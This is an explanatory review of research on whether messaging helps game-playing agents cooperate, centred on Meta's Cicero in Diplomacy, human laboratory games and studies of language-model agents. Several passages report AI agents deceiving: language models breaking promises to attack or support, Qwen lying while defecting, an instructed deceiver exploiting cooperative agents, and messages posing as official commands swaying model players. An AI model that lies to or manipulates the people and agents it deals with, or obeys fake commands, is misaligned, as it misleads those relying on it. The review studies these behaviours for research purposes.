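Meta's agent Cicero negotiates in English. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested how much this helps when Cicero plays against itself. In each of 180 games, three randomly chosen Ciceros could talk to one another, and the other four played in silence. The talkers used one of three kinds of messages, with 60 games for each:

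- ordinary English;
- only messages about moves and other game actions, which a program picked out by converting each sentence into a structured form called abstract meaning representation (AMR);
- random messages from old games.

The games stopped after 14 movement turns. The researchers then used a regression to separate the effect of messages on the number of supply centres held from the effect of the country played. The best kind of message, limited to game actions, added an estimated 0.2 centres (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia, the average power, added 2.8 centres (2.0 to 3.6).

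The 0.2-centre gain, though, is measured against random messages, not silence. If Cicero ignores random messages, the two comparisons are nearly equivalent. But the comparison with random messages would overstate the value of meaningful ones if the random messages mislead Cicero, and understate it if Cicero takes them as friendly. Comparing the talkers directly with the four silent players would answer the question better.

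The result also doesn't rule out a useful effect. If all 34 centres are occupied, the seven powers hold about 4.9 each on average, so the top of the interval would be a gain of nearly a fifth. Wongkamjan and colleagues have good evidence that the choice of country affects Cicero's results more than the kind of message does, but much weaker evidence that messages have no effect at all.

A second part of their research may explain why the effect was small. Before the negotiations in 24 games between people and Cicero, they recorded each player's planned moves. They counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if the other player ordered a suggested move that wasn't already in their plan.

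| Who tried to persuade whom | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% |

About 8% of messages contained an attempt to persuade, so roughly one message in 180 between two Ciceros changed an order (0.08 × 0.07), compared with one in 60 between two people. The program that detected persuasion missed about a quarter of cases, and it didn't count messages that built trust without suggesting a specific move. Still, Cicero's messages seem to have seldom changed another Cicero's orders.

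### Why deals helped more than conversation

The obvious difference between the experiments is that only one used binding deals. An agent with a binding deal can count on its partner to carry it out, while Cicero has to judge whether a promise is sincere. But Cicero was fairly honest with its copies. Wongkamjan and colleagues detected a broken commitment in only 0.57% of its messages to those copies. Their detection program made many mistakes, and the rate per promise must be higher because most messages contain no promise. Still, dishonesty doesn't look like the main reason that talking helped so little.

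Vagueness is a more likely explanation. Kramár and colleagues' exact plans specify both an attack and the matching support, but people's messages rarely do. Wongkamjan and colleagues' annotators read 8,878 messages from human games and found that only 598 fully described a move or other action. About half were unrelated to any action, and the rest left out details such as which unit would move. Cicero learned to write from human players, so its messages are probably vague in similar ways.

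Kramár and colleagues' protocol for exact plans helped much more than their protocol for peace deals, which also fits this explanation. The comparison isn't a clean test of exactness, because an exact plan can also organise a joint attack, while a peace deal can only prevent one.

Messages are also less useful between copies that can already predict each other. Kramár and colleagues' agents were copies too, but they chose their orders by responding to random guesses about what the others would do, so two copies could easily choose different plans. Cicero, like SearchBot, searches for good orders on every turn, and separate runs of SearchBot's search usually reached compatible plans. If Cicero's copies also tend to reach compatible plans before exchanging messages, many of their messages will suggest moves the recipient already planned to make, which would explain why they so rarely persuaded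 one another.

Other differences between the experiments make it hard to say how much each factor matters. One experiment counted wins and the other counted centres after 14 turns. Cicero's talkers had only two possible partners each, while some in Kramár and colleagues' experiment had five. A good test would be to give Cicero the Propose-Choose protocol, first with binding deals and then with non-binding ones. If exact but non-binding plans helped it much more than conversation did, vagueness would be the main problem.

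### People in the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers decide who may talk, so people who like talking can't choose the talking group. Researchers can also use games with a known best outcome. The table gives results from five such comparisons. With one-way messages, only one player in each pair can announce an intended action, and with two-way messages both can.

| Game and outcome | Silent | One-way | Two-way |
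|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, both take the risk (1992) | 0% | 53% | 90% |
| Stag hunt, both take the risk (1998) | 19% | 86% | |
| Battle of the sexes, choices fit together (1989) | 48% | 95% | 55% |
| Chicken, choices fit together (2000) | 48% | 53% | |
| Prisoner's dilemma, players who cooperate (2000) | 22% | 40% | |

In *Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992), paired players each chose between a safe option worth 800 and a risky one worth 1,000 if both chose it and nothing otherwise. Without messages, no pair reached the better outcome. With one-way messages, about half did, and with two-way messages, nearly all did.

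The battle of the sexes, which has the same structure as the support game, showed the opposite pattern. In *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1989), letting one player speak almost eliminated coordination failures, but letting both speak at once barely helped. Farrell's analysis implies this result, because two speakers can both claim the better role. An experimenter who allowed only one round of simultaneous announcements might wrongly conclude that such players lose very little when they can't send messages.

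In *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, Charness (1998) used three versions of Aumann's stag hunt, including one with Artemis and Calliope's payoffs multiplied by ten. One player marked an intended action on a slip of paper, which the other player saw before choosing. Pairs reached the better outcome 86% of the time with messages and 19% of the time without them, so most people believed a message that Aumann thought they should ignore.

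Charness then reversed the order, so that senders chose an action before writing the message, and receivers knew this. After a message promising to take the risk, pairs reached the better outcome only 46% of the time, which was not statistically distinguishable from the rate without messages. The same promise had much less effect when the sender had already made the decision. Diplomacy players can change their orders until the deadline, which is closer to the version in which messages worked.

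Messages did little in Charness's prisoner's dilemma. Senders promised to cooperate 80% of the time, yet about 90% of all choices were defections.

*Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2000) compared silence and one-way messages with a third condition, in which one player in each pair saw what the other had done in the previous round against a different partner. This comparison is especially relevant to no-press games because the third condition is a bit like Austria watching how Russia treats Turkey in Diplomacy.

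| Outcome | Silent | One-way message | Past action visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, players who cooperate | 22% | 40% | 40% |
| Stag hunt, choices fit together | 51% | 84% | 67% |
| Chicken, choices fit together | 48% | 53% | 44% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, seeing a past action helped as much as hearing a promise. In the stag hunt, it gave only about half the benefit of messages, and that gain could be due to chance. In chicken, each player wants to be aggressive while the other gives way, so the players need to choose different actions. Seeing a past action didn't help them do this. If Diplomacy works the same way, public orders can replace much of the talk about who is trustworthy, but little of the talk about who should attack and who should support.

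Most other laboratory studies concern social dilemmas, meaning the prisoner's dilemma and similar games for larger groups. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 estimates of the effect of talking and found that it raised cooperation by an average of 1.01 standard deviations. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average member of a talking group cooperates more than about 84% of people in a silent one. The effect was 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face discussion but only 0.46 for written messages, which puts the average person exchanging written messages above about 68% of the silent group. Talking also raised cooperation more in larger groups than in smaller ones.

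The kind of written message also matters. In her survey *Communication in Games*, Agranov reports that in social dilemmas, free conversation helps most, while messages that only state an intended action have little or no effect. These messages work better when the players' interests agree, as in the ordinary stag hunt.

AI agents may not get all the benefits that people get from talking face to face. *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) found that face-to-face talk raised cooperation by 56 percentage points. It attributes roughly 74% of this, or about 41 points, to players judging how cooperative the other person was and acting accordingly. If players do this from faces and voices, agents that exchange text would have to get the same information elsewhere, perhaps from the other player's past moves. Balliet's figure for written messages is therefore probably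 a better guide for AI agents than his overall average.

### Language models with and without a channel

Some of the largest effects of messages appear in studies of language models. In a pilot study in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), four models played a stag hunt together. Letting each model send a single word raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7% when all four were different. In groups of two pairs from the same model families, cooperation rose from 52.2% without messages to 100% with them. The lack of messages reduced cooperation less among similar models, as with Cicero's copies.

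*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) compares groups of language models under several kinds of communication. Cooperation averaged 59% without messages and 92% with public messages, whether or not the models could also send private ones. Results differed widely between models. With both kinds of message, Grok's cooperation rose from 4.5% to 95% and Gemini's from 55.5% to 99.5%, but Qwen's reached only 62%, and Qwen often lied while defecting.

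With private messages alone, cooperation averaged only 70%, and these messages reduced Gemini's cooperation from 55.5% to 31.5%. Human Diplomacy showed the reverse pattern, where private messages had a large effect and public ones had little. The games themselves probably explain the difference. In these groups, everyone benefits if everyone contributes, so a public promise can set a standard for the whole group. In Diplomacy, allies often cooperate against another player, who would see any public message.

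Groups that can't send messages can also do badly for reasons that have little to do with the lack of messages. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) ran 19,200 pairings of four small models. Each pair played one of four games for ten rounds, and in half the pairings each player sent a one-sentence message before every round. Messages raised the rate at which both players chose the cooperative action by 26 to 30 percentage points, and raised payoffs in every game. They also cut the rate at which players changed their action between rounds from 63.8% to 18.9%.

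One of the games, Harmony, has no conflict. Each player does better by cooperating whatever the other does, and gets 5 if both cooperate and 0 if neither does. Yet without messages, both copies of Qwen alternated between the two actions on every round in 591 of 600 pairs. In most of these pairs, they switched in step, so they averaged 2.5 per round instead of 5. Players shouldn't need messages to avoid this. Adding a sentence to the prompt seems to have reduced the switching, so much of the improvement may have come from correcting this odd habit instead of from exchanging information. Switching fell by only 8 and 15 percentage points for the two models that alternated less without messages, compared with 74 and 83 for the other two.

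*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) tested whether messages help players recover from accidents. Copies of a small model, Gemma 3 12B, played a prisoner's dilemma for 30 rounds, and the researchers reversed each player's chosen action 10% of the time. After both players had defected, a model with no special instructions returned to cooperation 9% of the time without messages and 22% of the time with them. If these rates held in every round, the model would take an average of about 11 rounds to try cooperating again without messages, and fewer than five with them.

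They also had groups of four share a supply of apples. In each round, a player could either harvest, which earned a payoff, or clean, which earned nothing but kept the supply from deteriorating. Some players had instructions to be benevolent or to deceive, while neutral players had instructions only to maximise their own payoff. The table gives average payoffs per round.

| Group | Single player, silent → talking | Each of the other three | Group total |
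|---|---|---|---|
| One deceiver, three benevolent | 3.76 → 7.13 | 2.14 → 1.38 | 10.18 → 11.27 |
| One deceiver, three neutral | 3.92 → 7.87 | 2.03 → 1.21 | 10.01 → 11.50 |
| One neutral, three benevolent | 4.03 → 1.50 | 1.72 → 2.39 | 9.19 → 8.67 |
| One benevolent, three neutral | 2.03 → 2.17 | 2.45 → 2.07 | 9.38 → 8.38 |

Messages raised the total in both groups with a deceiver, but the deceiver's share rose by more than the total did, so the other players ended up worse off than without messages. In the two groups without a deceiver, messages lowered the total because the players coordinated to clean too often and left apples unharvested. Neither effect would show up in a study that measured only how often players cleaned.

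These experiments make it easy to compare the same model with and without messages, but their results depend heavily on the model and the prompt. Lorè and colleagues' models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Tirapongprasert and colleagues used only one model, with 12 billion, so neither study is much of a guide to how the strongest current models would behave without messages. Experiments that pair people with AI are rarer, and *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes communication in strategic interaction between people and AI as "almost entirely untested".

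## The case for banning messages in research, and the objections

Messages often help agents cooperate, so researchers who want cooperative agents need a good reason to ban them. The original reason was practical, as Paquette and colleagues wanted an agent that understood the game before it had to handle human language.

### Learning strategy before language

Paquette and colleagues chose the no-press game so that DipNet could learn the mechanics without also learning to talk. Anthony and colleagues chose it to concentrate on strategy among many players. Their case assumes that a negotiator has to know which plans are worth proposing, that learning to find good plans first and talk about them later is easier than learning both at once, and that what an agent learns without messages stays useful once messages are allowed.

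The last premise is the doubtful one. Wongkamjan and colleagues, who title part of their paper "Diplomacy without Communication is not Diplomacy", argue that a master of the game must persuade allies to help and must hide a coming betrayal behind carefully worded messages. If these skills are central to Diplomacy, an agent that can't send messages is learning a different game.

Cicero is a good test because many of its developers had just built the silent agent Diplodocus. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that Cicero had an average score of 25.8% over 40 online games, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. Much of Cicero's strategy came from research on the silent game. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) write in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that they adapted for dialogue the leading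 method for the silent game, the version of piKL used in Diplodocus. Cicero also learned the value of each position through self-play without messages.

The planner needed two changes to handle private conversations, which don't occur in games without messages. If Germany has secretly agreed to support France into either Munich or the Ruhr, and Cicero predicts the two players' orders separately, it will wrongly expect many cases where Germany supports one move and France makes the other. And if Cicero, playing Italy, discusses a move to Venice with Austria, it shouldn't expect France to react to a conversation that France never saw.

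Cicero therefore plans with one other player at a time, using only the messages the two have exchanged. It then combines its predictions, giving more weight to orders that tend to go together. The weight of a combination of orders a is

w(a) = P(a) / ∏ P(aⱼ).

Here P(a) is the probability of the whole combination in a learned model of joint play, and P(aⱼ) is the probability of player j's part on its own. Suppose that in this model Germany and France each choose Munich half the time and the Ruhr half the time, but match 90% of the time. Each of the two matching combinations then has a probability of 45%. If the choices were independent, each combination would have a probability of 25%, so each match has a weight of 0.45/0.25 = 1.8 and each mismatch has a weight of 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. If Cicero's separate predictions are also 50/50, these weights raise the expected rate of matching from 50% to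 90%.

Cicero needed new components to handle language. Its developers trained a language model on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 games. Before each message, Cicero's planner selects an "intent", which consists of planned orders for itself and desired orders for the recipient, and the language model writes a message to match. Experts rated messages from three versions of the model in 126 situations.

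| What the language model received | Fits the board | Fits the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and board | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% |

Knowing the plan improved the messages on all three measures, as we would expect if learning strategy first helps. But filters for nonsense still rejected 53% of the messages the language model generated in Cicero's tournament games.

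The planner also helps Cicero handle dishonest offers. In one example, Cicero is playing France and asks England to end a fight. If England simply agrees, Cicero withdraws its fleet and starts moving its armies away from the coast. If England also asks it to give up Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies in place. Leaving would make it too vulnerable, a danger an agent can learn to recognise without any language.

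Cicero's training did not fully separate strategy from language. Cicero practised without messages, but its training kept it close to a model of how people play when they can talk. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that the orders in human games reflect the players' conversations, so a model of those orders captures much of the effect of talking. An agent that had seen only silent games might have learned less useful strategies.

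Cicero also inherited much the same weakness that SearchBot has with signals. It accounts for how a message might change this turn's orders, but not for how it might affect a relationship over several turns. This may be one reason why Cicero was less persuasive than people. Comparing it with a similar agent trained with messages from the start would show whether training without messages was the cause.

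Some evidence suggests that talk and success go together for people. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label eight tactics in players' messages, such as compliments, apologies and discussion of moves. Players who used a given tactic more tended to gain more supply centres in that year of the game. The correlations ranged from 0.13 for personal thoughts to 0.24 for discussing moves, so even the strongest accounts for only about 6% of the variation in gains.

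These correlations don't show that the messages caused the gains. A player whose attacks are going well has more to discuss, and good players write more anyway. Brown and colleagues found that the top 5% of players sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average. Discussing moves also takes both skills, since a player who can't find a good move has little to propose.

Cicero's results support a modest version of the original argument. A planner for games without messages was well worth building first, but its developers had to change it before it could handle secrets, and it didn't make Cicero persuasive.

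### Finding out why an agent wins

When an agent that can talk wins a game, people may credit its messages for what its orders achieved. In a study by Wongkamjan and colleagues, Cicero won 20 of 24 games against people despite being less persuasive than they were, and the researchers attribute its success to strategy. Yet The Washington Post called Cicero "adept at negotiation and trickery". If messages are banned, nobody can credit an agent's wins to its conversation.

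Fluent messages can also distract from weak play. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes a test bed in which language models play the full game, with messages, without special training. The game engine rejected 6 to 14% of the models' orders. One small model, Mistral-Small, ordered its units to hold 58.9% of the time, and a more aggressive prompt cut this to 24.1%. Another, Devstral-Small, won three games in ten as France with the original prompt and nine in ten with the aggressive one. Someone reading only the messages could easily miss these failures of basic play.

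Duffy and colleagues also compared their two best models, OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2, with and without messages. Each played France against six copies of Devstral-Small. The score combined years survived, centres held and, for a winner, how early the win came. With messages, o3 led by 0.65 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.79). Without messages, o3 led by 3.1 points (p = 0.021). The researchers suggest that o3 had held back in the games with messages because it was on good terms with the other players and reluctant to take their territory.

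That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The p-values imply standard errors of about 2.4 points with messages and 1.3 without. o3's lead was about 2.5 points larger without messages, but the standard error of that difference is about 2.7, so the increase could be due to chance. The smaller error without messages may matter more. If it is typical, researchers would need about three and a half times as many games with messages as without to compare two models equally precisely.

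A sceptic could reply that banning messages removes a skill from the test as well as noise. If o3 really is too loyal to its allies, a silent test would miss that important fact about it. A silent score isn't a pure measure of tactics either, since DORA did very well or very badly depending on whether its opponents shared its conventions. Researchers can answer this by testing the same agents with and without messages and reporting both results, because a silent score alone is a poor guide to how an agent will do when it can talk.

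Banning messages also helps in tests against people, because it makes a machine harder to spot. Brown and colleagues report that several people in an earlier experiment without messages tried to identify the agent so they could attack it, but often couldn't. Wongkamjan and colleagues' players knew that some opponents were machines and became good at picking them out during the game. When players can identify an agent, it might do badly simply because they gang up on it.

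### Conventions that a message could repair

Banning messages exposes agents that rely on private conventions, because they visibly fail as soon as they meet a stranger. If the agents could send messages, they might explain their conventions, and a researcher could overlook how much they depended on a familiar partner. For example, when Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 disagreed about whether a light meant a cat or a dog, a one-sentence message would have prevented the mistake.

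But language is itself a convention. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* points out that an agent trained from scratch by self-play would almost certainly not end up using English. Bakhtin and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which such agents completed their tasks well in a language that people couldn't interpret. A message channel would probably have given DORA a second set of private habits, so letting agents like it talk would not have fixed their problems with coordination.

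The argument works better for language models, which already share English and can use it to cover up a mismatch. Critics can still fairly ask why the mismatch matters if the models will always be able to talk. One answer is that messages often leave out details, as most do in human Diplomacy games. Two agents with different habits may read the same vague promise differently, and a silent test can reveal those differences in advance.

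### Removing lies and false suspicions

Banning messages prevents agents from making verbal promises, which language models do not keep reliably. Duffy and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify the promises four models made in their games and check them against the orders that followed.

| Promise | Share broken, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| To stay neutral | 10–30% |
| Not to attack | 19–49% |
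| To join an attack | 60–78% |
| To support a unit | 66–76% |

Some of these broken promises may be mistakes. Duffy and colleagues counted a failure to act as a broken promise, and found that language models often wrote invalid support orders. A model that tried to give the support it had promised but wrote an invalid order could therefore be counted as breaking its promise.

Honest players attract suspicion too. In Wongkamjan and colleagues' games, people marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. Yet the researchers detected broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, about half the rate between people. People also missed most real lies, catching only five of the 45 that other people told them.

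Messages can manipulate language models by posing as commands as well as by lying. In another of Duffy and colleagues' experiments, a model playing Turkey tried to win over six hostile powers, all played by Mistral-Small. Lies softened a power's attitude 11% of the time, and messages posing as official commands did so 31% of the time. Banning messages would block both kinds of manipulation, but the experiment measured only the attitudes the models reported, not whether they changed their orders.

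Players can still deceive each other when messages are banned, for example by supporting a neighbour one turn and attacking it the next. The ban also makes deception harder to study, because there are no promises to compare with a player's orders. If Italy attacks Trieste after supporting it, it may have planned the betrayal or changed its mind. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses *Among Us*, a game in which hidden impostors try to eliminate the rest of a crew, because players hold short meetings and also make visible moves. Researchers can therefore compare what agents say with what they do.

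A ban is therefore useful for studying cooperation without the complication of lying, or for measuring how much harm lies do, but it is a poor choice for studying lying itself.

### Real settings without a channel

Researchers sometimes justify games like silent Diplomacy by pointing to real problems. Anthony and colleagues mention planning routes around congestion, negotiating contracts and dealing with clients, all of which mix shared and conflicting interests. But people negotiate contracts and deal with clients mainly by talking, so only the congestion example naturally fits a game without messages.

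Even there, the analogy is imperfect. Drivers at a junction can't hold a conversation, but they can watch each other and brake, while Diplomacy players see each other's orders only after committing to their own. Traffic law also sets who should go first. The equivalent in the support game would be a rule that Austria always attacks.

Robots on the same team usually share a goal, so their problem is closer to Hanabi than to Diplomacy. Yuan and colleagues' experiments with two copies of a model are a better comparison. A shared method and different labels helped those copies, and a team's designer could provide both.

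Competing sellers are probably the closest match, because the law gives them good reason not to discuss prices. But pricing experiments reproduce their situation much more directly than a board game does.

A complete ban is also the wrong model for a slow or untrusted channel. Ordinary Diplomacy already has an untrusted channel, since anyone can lie, and a researcher could imitate a slow one by delivering messages a turn late. Agents that have always played without messages may have learned to rely on signals, so they could cope better than agents that suddenly lose a channel they depend on. To test for that kind of failure, researchers would have to train agents with messages and then cut them off.

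Many language-model agents now have channels designed for communication. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) studies negotiation over A2A and MCP, two standards that connect agents to each other and to software tools. It reports better results from structured protocols than from letting the agents "chat it out". An engineer building such a system is often deciding what kind of messages agents should send, rather than whether they should send any.

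### How silent the silent game really is

Agents in a silent game can still coordinate by watching each other's orders, or because they share a model or training data.

Cicero's self-play is an extreme case. The seven simulated players exchanged no messages, but a single model chose all their orders together. In the support game, such a model could assign the attack to Austria and the support to Italy in one draw, and the plan would succeed every time, as if a mediator had told each player what to do. Cicero can't coordinate this way with its opponents in a real game, where it controls only one power, but its training allowed such coordination without messages.

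Removing a message channel therefore isn't enough to prevent coordination, as the experiments with pricing algorithms also showed. Anyone who needs agents to act independently also has to consider what the agents can see of each other's actions, whether they share a model or training data, and whether they will meet again.

Researchers who report that agents cooperated "without communication" should describe these conditions too. They can also vary the conditions, for example by hiding past orders or replacing copies with separately trained agents.

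### What the ban is still good for

Silent Diplomacy remains a way to test planning methods with relatively little computation. Xu and colleagues used it in 2025 for DipLLM partly to reduce the computation needed for training, noting that Cicero's developers had used up to 448 graphics processors to generate practice games. Those games had no messages either. Bakhtin and colleagues judged that simulating the conversations would require an extremely large amount of computation, and Cicero and its human opponents exchanged an average of 292 messages per game.

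This advantage may be shrinking. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to language models that bargain in words, unlike the older programs it describes, which worked only with numbers and could not add arguments to an offer. Duffy and colleagues could test a small model in 20 full games with messages for about $15, although the same test cost $250 for o3.

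For language models that talk by default, banning messages is now most useful as a control, as in Duffy and colleagues' comparison of o3 and Kimi-K2. Such comparisons need care because adding a message channel usually means adding instructions. Lorè and colleagues told the models that could send messages that these were tools for influencing behaviour, and that the other player might not follow through. These instructions could change how a model plays even if it never read a message. A third group that received the same instructions but exchanged meaningless messages would help separate the effect of the instructions from that of the messages.

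Test beds designed for conversation may also put silent agents at a disadvantage. Duffy and colleagues found that their models gave more successful orders when the prompt left out the orders from previous turns. Leaving them out is sensible if the models can talk, but in a silent game a player needs those past orders to notice an offer of peace. The models also rarely used support orders, and 12 worked examples did little to make their supports succeed more often. If such models fail to cooperate in silence, it may be because they can't send or read the signals.

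Researchers can also limit messages without banning them. Paquette and colleagues' game engine works with DAIDE, a standard for Diplomacy programs that defines 14 levels of language. At level 0, programs are silent, and by level 20 they can propose peace, alliances and specific orders. Running the same agents at several levels would show which kinds of messages help them most. If proposing exact orders gave agents most of the benefit of free conversation, for example, engineers could allow those proposals without allowing every kind of lie and fake command.
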